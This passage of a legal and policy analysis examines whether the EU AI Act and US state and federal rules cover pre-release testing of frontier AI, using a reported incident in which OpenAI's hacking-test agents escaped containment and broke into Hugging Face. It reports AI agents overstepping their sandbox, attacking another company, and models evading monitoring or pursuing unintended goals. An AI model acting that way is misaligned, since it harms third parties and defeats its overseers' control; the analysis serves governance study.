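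Even if the Act covers internal use, someone must first show that the developer had moved from testing the model to using it, which is the hardest step in deciding whether the Act covers a test. A regulator would look for signs that staff relied on the model's work. OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model, which mixed research with testing, would be difficult to classify.

Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested. A developer that wants to be safe should assume the Act applies once European staff start relying on a model, and a regulator should not assume it would win a case.

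### What a covered provider must do

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Providers may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign the Code, PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. It often requires them to manage risk with methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out.

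Several of its measures apply throughout a model's life, including development before release:

- Measure 1.2 requires evaluations when certain thresholds are crossed, such as a change in the computing power used for training or in the tools that the model can use.
- Measure 4.2 allows a provider to continue developing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable.
- Commitment 5 requires safety measures that keep those risks acceptable, and containment during a hacking test would be an obvious example.

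Of the measures, Measure 4.2 could have mattered most when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026. Before restarting, a provider bound by it would have had to consider whether the risk was still acceptable. But under Measure 4.1, the provider also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper suggest that developers could use this freedom to describe their internal environments as lower-risk and protect them less.

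These duties seem to conflict with Article 2(8), since the Act excludes testing before release and the Code requires risk assessment during the same period. Kwon and Casper note that the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, which helps explain this. The most workable interpretation is that the duty takes effect when the provider markets the model, but also covers the model's earlier development. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU must then test it properly from the start, or it will be unable to show later that it did. A company that abandons the release, perhaps because the tests went badly, would never have to show how it tested the model.

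### Which written reports depend on marketing

The Code provides for two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes at a high level how the provider manages risk across its models. The Model Report is much more detailed, giving evaluation results and describing what the particular model can do. It must also describe how the provider has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and which versions the provider has sold or used. Under Measure 7.3, the report outlines how the provider intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

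Only the Model Report depends on placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model used only internally, European regulators would mainly receive the Framework, which sets out the company's general policy, and any reports of serious incidents. Regulators would not learn from these what the model could do.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument that the Act covers internal models. If an integrated model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, the condition for a Model Report also seems to be met. Kwon and Casper don't address this. A regulator who relied on Recital 97 could reasonably demand the full report, and a developer could reply that the Code's drafters had an actual sale in mind.

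Providers must also update a Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains access to more tools. The provider decides whether a change is material, based on whether it has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier safety justification no longer holds. A long series of small changes might therefore never lead to an update.

### One test run, two models

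OpenAI's July test shows how the steps work together, because the agents ran on two models with different legal positions. Suppose that all the staff and computers were in the United States, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU and counted as a model with systemic risk. A launch in the United States alone does not place a model on the EU market, so the date of EU availability should always be checked.

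On these assumptions, the Act covers Sol during the test. The exclusion in Article 2(8) ended when Sol went on sale in the EU, and the Act applies even though the test took place in America. It also applies even though OpenAI had switched off its classifiers, because the model under test was still Sol. OpenAI therefore had to assess and reduce Sol's systemic risks. Since Sol's agents took part in the attack, OpenAI would also have had to consider whether its safety justification in the Model Report still held.

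The research model falls outside the Act because OpenAI had not placed it on the market. Article 2(8) excludes testing before that point, and Article 3(63) leaves models used for research before then out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI had connected the model to tools, which made it part of an AI system, but testing it in the United States does not count as own use in the Union.

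The legal position would change if staff in a European office had also been using the research model for their daily work, as the last column of the table shows.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, on sale in the EU | Research model, tested in the US only | Research model, also used by staff in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed on the EU market | Yes | No | Arguably, through Recital 97 |
| Exclusion for testing, Article 2(8) | Ended at EU release | Applies | Arguably ended at first internal use |
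| Duties under Article 55 | Yes | No | Arguably |
| Model Report under the Code | Yes, with updates | No | Disputable |

Most of the agents ran on the research model, so the Act would have applied to only about one in twenty. In practice the effect could have been wider, because both models ran in the same environment and any containment required for Sol would also have held the other agents. If OpenAI had run the test on the research model alone, the Commission would not have had Sol as a starting point.

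OpenAI might also have built the research model by training Sol further. The Commission could then argue that it was a version of Sol, not a new model, and the Model Report covers versions that a provider uses as well as those it sells. Before deciding that a test is outside the Act, a developer should therefore check both where the model came from and whether anyone can buy it.

The Commission could not have acted at the time, even for Sol. The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information or access to a model did not begin until 2 August 2026, 20 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off.

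## Deciding whether US state law covers a test

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that share most of their wording. None has a general exclusion for testing like the one in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, and several duties apply whether or not the developer has released the model. But most of these duties concern documents, and few affect how a company runs a test.

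Whether one of the laws covers a test depends first on whether the model is large enough, then on whether the developer earns enough, and then on whether the developer is releasing the model, using it internally or doing neither. In New York it also depends on where the work is done.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but some of its duties don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

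### The size of the model and of the company

All three laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If OpenAI built its research model by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, the computing used to train Sol would count toward the research model's total. New York originally set a second criterion, a training cost above $100 million, but dropped it to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

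Only a few models exceed the threshold today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Tests during training are harder to classify. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with enough computing power, so a snapshot from halfway through pretraining may not yet qualify. In California and New York, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computing power, so it could have duties before it has a frontier model. The Illinois definition does not mention intention. These distinctions matter little to a company that already has several frontier models, but they might matter to a newcomer testing its first one.

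The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It has no duties concerning internal use, and the clauses that set civil penalties for breaking these rules name only large developers.

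The revenue threshold exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a test is. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a very capable model and have almost no revenue. All of its work would be testing and internal use, but the laws' internal-use duties would not apply to it.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, which is hard while only the developer knows how much computing it used.

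### Release, internal use or neither

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The New York Legislature adopted this exclusion word for word. The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version printed before final passage, adds "researching" to the purposes.

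A developer can give an unreleased model to METR, Irregular or AISI for testing without deploying it. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A company that tests a model but never deploys it does not have to publish one.

The exclusion depends on the main purpose, so it probably doesn't apply to a partner that receives a model to do its own work, even if the partner also reports faults. The companies that used Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security would be an example.

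None of the three laws defines internal use, and it is unclear whether a safety test counts. In ordinary English, OpenAI used its research model when it ran it on ExploitGym. But the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, which suggests that testing a model in order to build it is development, not use. A regulator could argue that a developer who runs hundreds of agents for days is using the model in any sense that matters for safety. The reading that excludes such tests from use fits the text better, but no court has ruled on it.

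Some duties apply even when a test is neither deployment nor internal use. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, which must cover, among other things, the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. It must also be truthful about catastrophic risk and report a critical safety incident during a test as it would after release.

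Because the definition of catastrophic risk includes development, the framework should address dangers that arise during testing. But the definition covers only dangers involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. So a framework could comply with all three laws without mentioning an agent that steals credentials from another company.

### What developers must do about internal use

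Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" this and the other required topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The New York wording gives the state a slightly stronger basis for rejecting a vague framework.

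The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and protections when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. No statute defines "extensively", so the developer can set the boundary in its own framework, and the laws don't require a strict one. For example, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published its test results, and a lawyer could place the start of extensive use almost anywhere in that period.

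Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state, but New York's office has to agree to the change. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois law also requires regular summaries.

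The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it may then be breaking its own framework. Three months is also a long interval when a test can go wrong within days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a week after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, so a quarterly summary could at best have described the break-in afterwards.

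The summaries are confidential, and all three states exempt them from public records requests. This makes sense because a detailed account of how a model evades monitoring would help attackers. As a result, outsiders will know that a developer has a policy on internal use but not what it found when it applied the policy.

### New York's register and territorial limit

From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York. This is the clearest case of a duty that can begin before release, because developing a model triggers it.

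The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, but contains little about safety. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes. The state can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a valid filing. Illinois copied the scheme but requires renewal every year. A regulator can use such a register to find out which company to call after an incident, but not which models are being tested.

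RAISE applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Crowell & Moring argues that the three laws reach any developer whose models are available to users in those states, wherever the company is based. That reasoning covers released models, but an unreleased model has no users, so RAISE would apply only if the model had some other connection to New York, such as engineers in Manhattan who help to train it or a data centre in the state that runs it.

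It is less clear whether New York law would cover a test in which an agent running in California broke into a server in New York. New York could argue that the model was operating "in part" in the state. But a court might well hold that a model operates where its weights are running, in which case the server's location would not bring the test under New York law.

### An unreleased model in a contractor's hands

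Suppose that in February 2027 a company in San Francisco has an unreleased model above the threshold. The company earned several billion dollars the year before and sells older frontier models throughout the United States. It sends a version of the unreleased model with the refusals and filters removed to a contractor in New York, which runs hacking tests on its own computers. Nobody at the company uses the unreleased model for other work.

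Under California law, sending the model to the contractor is not deployment, because the main purpose is evaluation. The company therefore does not have to publish a transparency report, but it must comply with its framework, including any commitments on outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. It has to provide a summary of its risk assessment only if the test counts as internal use and it has done such an assessment. If its engineers began to write code with the model, the internal-use duties would clearly apply.

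New York's RAISE Act also covers this model because the contractor runs it in the state. Its duties are much the same as California's, but it requires a more detailed framework. If the contractor ran only the sandbox in New York and the model stayed on servers in California, the company could argue that the act did not apply to the test. The company would have to register either way because it sells its older models in New York.

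In Illinois the company must register for the same reason. Starting in 2027, it must also send summaries of any internal-use assessments. The engrossed bill does not require a framework until 1 January 2028, so the test cannot violate an Illinois framework before then.

| Duty in February 2027 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on the tested model | Not before release | Not before release | Not before release |
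| Compliance with a published framework | Yes | Yes, because the model runs there | From 2028 |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | Only if the test is internal use | Only if the test is internal use | Only if the test is internal use |
| Registration of the developer | No | Yes | Yes |

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't change any of these answers. None of the statutes mentions safeguards-off testing, sandboxes or internet access. The company's framework could matter, though, if it promises to keep certain protections on the company's most capable models. The company must then check that the promise allows an exception for tests.

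The contractor has almost no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or host other companies' models are not frontier developers. It is less clear whether the registration penalty applies to the contractor, because in New York and Illinois it covers "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. A careful contractor would ask the developer for proof of registration.

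The contractor's staff also have less protection than the developer's if they object to a dangerous test. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions shortly before the final vote. The Illinois bill protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents but does not mention contractors. RAISE has no whistleblower section. Other employment laws may still help the contractor's staff.

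### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to enacting a stricter law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch", and clarified their legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

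When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove as dangerous. The blogger thezvi quotes the veto message in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* but doesn't believe it, arguing that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement at the time that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

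After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on their report in July 2025 and described the new version in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The legislature then weakened SB 53. One version required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law requires none. The final amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosures, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). As a result, the state now receives these assessments privately.

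Wiener's assessment of SB 53 changed during 2026. In February he said it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for a month, recommended it as a national standard, and predicted that audits might return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). By September, after state officials had concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, he was arguing that Newsom should have accepted the original bill (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

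SB 1047 might not have prevented the breach either. A kill switch would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop its agents and its on-call staff decided in June that the run could continue. Outside auditors might have questioned OpenAI's shared package service, and the prospect of liability might have made the company more careful about restarting the tests, but nobody can show that these effects would have been enough.

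On 4 September, Wiener joined Alex Bores, who wrote the New York law, and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, in asking developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that the pact would not replace government action.

### A framework with no minimum standard

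SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework but lets it choose nearly everything in it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the same point and adds that a company must follow the framework it writes.

A large developer must comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can sue it if it doesn't. This encourages cautious drafting. A company that promises to isolate every test machine from the internet can be penalised when one is connected, but it would have much more room to defend itself if it had promised only "appropriate" containment. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

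Critics think this gives developers too much freedom. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law in force or currently proposed requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. The group says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, finds only partial or vague alignment, and calls the law "foundational but limited".

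The case for starting with transparency is that legislators do not yet know which safety practices work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may write ineffective rules into law, while those that wait may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their safety practices and by giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

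This is a reasonable argument for not writing a detailed test standard into a statute in 2025. Containment methods that looked adequate then would probably have been out of date by the following summer. The argument depends, however, on the evidence reaching the government, and in 2026 the most important evidence about testing came from elsewhere. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI later published its own account, and SB 53 did not oblige either of them to do so. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to get more information about serious incidents and needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models. (Some of the people behind the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.)

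Published frameworks are becoming the usual American approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around them and mentions a similar bill in Michigan.

OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it to models "under training or evaluation". Its proposal would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request suggests that OpenAI does not think the law already requires such monitoring.

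In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on frameworks, a kill switch and wider incident reporting. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published the recommendations on 18 November, and that they include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. These proposals do not change existing law. Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026) notes that two bills Newsom signed after the 2026 session deal with state oversight of AI auditors and verifiers.

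New York may be able to move sooner, because RAISE lets the office that administers it adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use that power to ask large developers for their testing plans without new legislation, although a developer might challenge a rule that went beyond the act's reporting duties.

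## What the US federal government can require

No federal statute regulates how developers test frontier models. In 2026 the government relied on voluntary agreements and older laws written for other purposes, while Congress debated several bills but passed none. The table shows which instruments bind developers and whether each could affect a test of an unreleased model.

| Instrument | Binding on developers | Effect on a test before release | Status in December 2026 |
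|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, on government access to new models | No | A developer may involve the government during development | In force |
| White House Accord, a pledge by six companies | No | Could cover a company's internal controls on tests | Signed 29 September |
| Export controls | Yes | Only if the model goes abroad or to a foreign national | In force |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules on business practices | Yes | Possible after harm or a misleading claim | Inquiry confirmed 30 September |
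| Computer-crime law | Yes | Same as for a released model | In force |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | If passed | Duty to cooperate, but no sanction before release | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | If passed | Exempts events in structured testing | Not passed |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | If passed | Unclear | Negotiators were drafting it in September |
| FRONTIER Act | If passed | Depends on the new text | Sponsor is rewriting it |

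### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the strongest ones. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

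A developer can ask the government about a model that is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, this period comes before partners receive the model, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before the later public release. The difference would matter for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to partners.

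All of this is optional, and Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Earlier drafts had a longer, 90-day window, and one unsigned version made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Companies may still find it hard to refuse. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a law-firm analysis, suggests that participation could become nearly mandatory in practice because companies that stay out risk national-security scrutiny and reputational damage. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic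 a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

The White House says the agencies met their deadline. An official told Semafor that the framework was complete by 1 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported two days later that the White House had not published it. Accounts differ on how much the companies helped to write it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's sources said the companies had not seen the details before an official briefing.

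The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

The order does little to make testing safer. Government evaluators learn how well a model can hack, but Section 3 does not cover the developer's sandbox, network connections or monitoring. The order is also hard to apply to OpenAI's research model, which had no planned release date from which to count back 30 days.

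The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could also attract attackers. The government can already test unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, under separate agreements with CAISI, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, but these agreements are also voluntary.

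### Export controls and other existing law

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control authority to suspend global access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, a newsletter commentary. Export-control law lets the department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the United States or reach foreign nationals inside it. A company that cannot reliably tell which users are foreign nationals may have to cut off access for everyone.

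Export controls depend on who receives a model, which makes them a poor tool for regulating tests. When OpenAI ran its agents on its own computers, their commands reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not transfer the model's weights to anyone. To apply export controls, the Commerce Department would have to argue that an agent's actions on someone else's server amount to exporting the agent's software, which would be a very broad reading of "export."

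Export controls could also block useful tests. Sending an unreleased model to the UK's AISI, or letting a foreign researcher examine its weights, is the kind of transfer they are meant to restrict. AISI was running Mythos 5 in late July, so by then the suspension had either ended or allowed its work.

The White House also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the government had vetted for the first twelve days of its launch, AI Central reports. The White House could not have compelled this under Executive Order 14409, which authorises no preclearance. It probably needed only OpenAI's consent. The limits on who could use Sol did not affect how OpenAI tested it.

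These episodes may also discourage voluntary review, because a company that lets officials test a model gives them evidence they could use to suspend it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance.

Computer-crime law applies to both tests and products. Section 4 of the executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into a computer. This changes prosecutors' priorities but creates no new offence. These laws are easiest to apply when a person sends an agent to attack a stranger, and harder when a developer's agents escape against its wishes.

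### The White House Accord and the FTC

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Internal controls could include the rules for a test environment, so the Accord could apply well before a model's release. But it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

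Trump then chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton may be able to coordinate agencies, but a president cannot give an official new power over private companies just by appointing him. An order to stop a test would still have to be authorized by statute.

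The FTC does have such a statute, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and can demand documents from companies. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted the inquiry, though the FTC may since have added the breach to its scope.

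The ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies whether or not a model has been released. The FTC could argue that a company deceived its customers if it claimed its tests were contained and knew they were not. It could also argue that carelessness is unfair if it exposes another company's customers to a break-in. A company that signed the Accord and never appointed an auditor might face a deception case over its public promise. These arguments are untested, and the FTC could use them only after something had gone wrong. It has no power to approve a test in advance.

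### Bills in Congress

None of the federal bills on frontier models had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Section 4(a) would require every covered developer to take part and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This duty would apply even during testing, before a system goes on sale, because Section 3(7) covers anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

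Section 4(b) of the bill bars a developer that has not complied with Section 4(a) from deploying a system, which Section 3(8) defines as releasing it or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill's duties would therefore be unenforceable for a system that never leaves the company. A developer could use such a system for years in breach of Section 4(a), and the department might never find out, because it can request material only from companies it already knows about.

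The definition of deployment could also affect outside testing. The wording that Kwon and Casper quote from the federal bill lacks the state laws' exclusion for evaluators, so, read literally, it might count sending a model to a contractor for testing as deployment. A developer would then face a sanction for using outside testers but not for keeping all its testing in-house.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland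 Security, would update these definitions every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model, cut off users and shut the system down. It would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step, such as suspending some accounts. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Civil penalties would generally be up to $2 million a day, rising to as much as $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which include the duty to obey a shutdown order.

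The bill might cover some unreleased models. It applies to companies based on the products they sell, but it defines the technology only by the cost of computing. OpenAI might therefore need a working off switch for its research model as well as for Sol. The bill would not cover a laboratory with no products.

The bill's definition of a covered incident takes away much of this benefit because it counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The definition includes concealment from a monitoring system and "loss-of-control" scenarios, in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Neither requires deaths or a minimum amount of damage, so apart from the testing exclusion, they could in principle describe what happened at Hugging Face.

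The exemption makes sense for ordinary tests, because developers deliberately check whether a model resists being shut down and would otherwise have to report every worrying result as an incident. It makes much less sense for an escape. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the attack was exempt.

The government could reply that the break-in took place outside the test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a "controlled environment" and this environment was no longer under control. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could apply the exemption even where control had failed. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had announced the breach, so it was probably not written with an escaped test in mind.

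The shutdown power is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill requires the Secretary to first determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so Homeland Security could not stop a risky test before an incident. The bill was in committee in August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

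In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on frontier developers. According to AI Central, it would require them to design products that minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. The focus on products suggests that this rule, too, would apply at release, though a broadly worded duty could also cover how a company runs its tests. AI Central criticises the bill, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own proposals, for ignoring how companies build sandboxes, fix flaws in their infrastructure and run capability tests. The breach supports this criticism, since a federal assessment of a finished model would not have examined OpenAI's shared package service.

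### Whether federal law should displace state law

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Because state laws contain nearly all the binding duties on frontier developers in the United States, preemption could remove rules on testing without replacing them.

The industry's first major attempt to block state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The administration then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI laws that conflict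 with it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Its argument looks strong for testing laws, because a court would normally look for a federal rule that the state law conflicts with, and Congress has not passed one on testing frontier models.

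Political pressure has been more effective. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress could override state law by statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The preemption would cover only laws on AI development (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). That limit would do little to protect state testing laws, because testing is part of development.

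On 23 July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of the state duties that affect testing fall into those areas, so states could no longer strengthen them. Whether the existing laws would survive might depend on how a court read "new".

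Section 9(b) might still leave room for state rules on containment. A law requiring developers to isolate test machines from the internet would not concern transparency, audits, or incident reports. California might also be able to require monitoring of models under test, as OpenAI proposed in August, though perhaps not reports on what the monitoring found.

A national law would have advantages too. It could cover a test anywhere in the country, whereas New York's act requires some connection with the state, and a federal agency could investigate an incident that involved companies in several states. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Fiefia said that "three years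 is a lifetime in AI" and objects to freezing state law while the technology changes.

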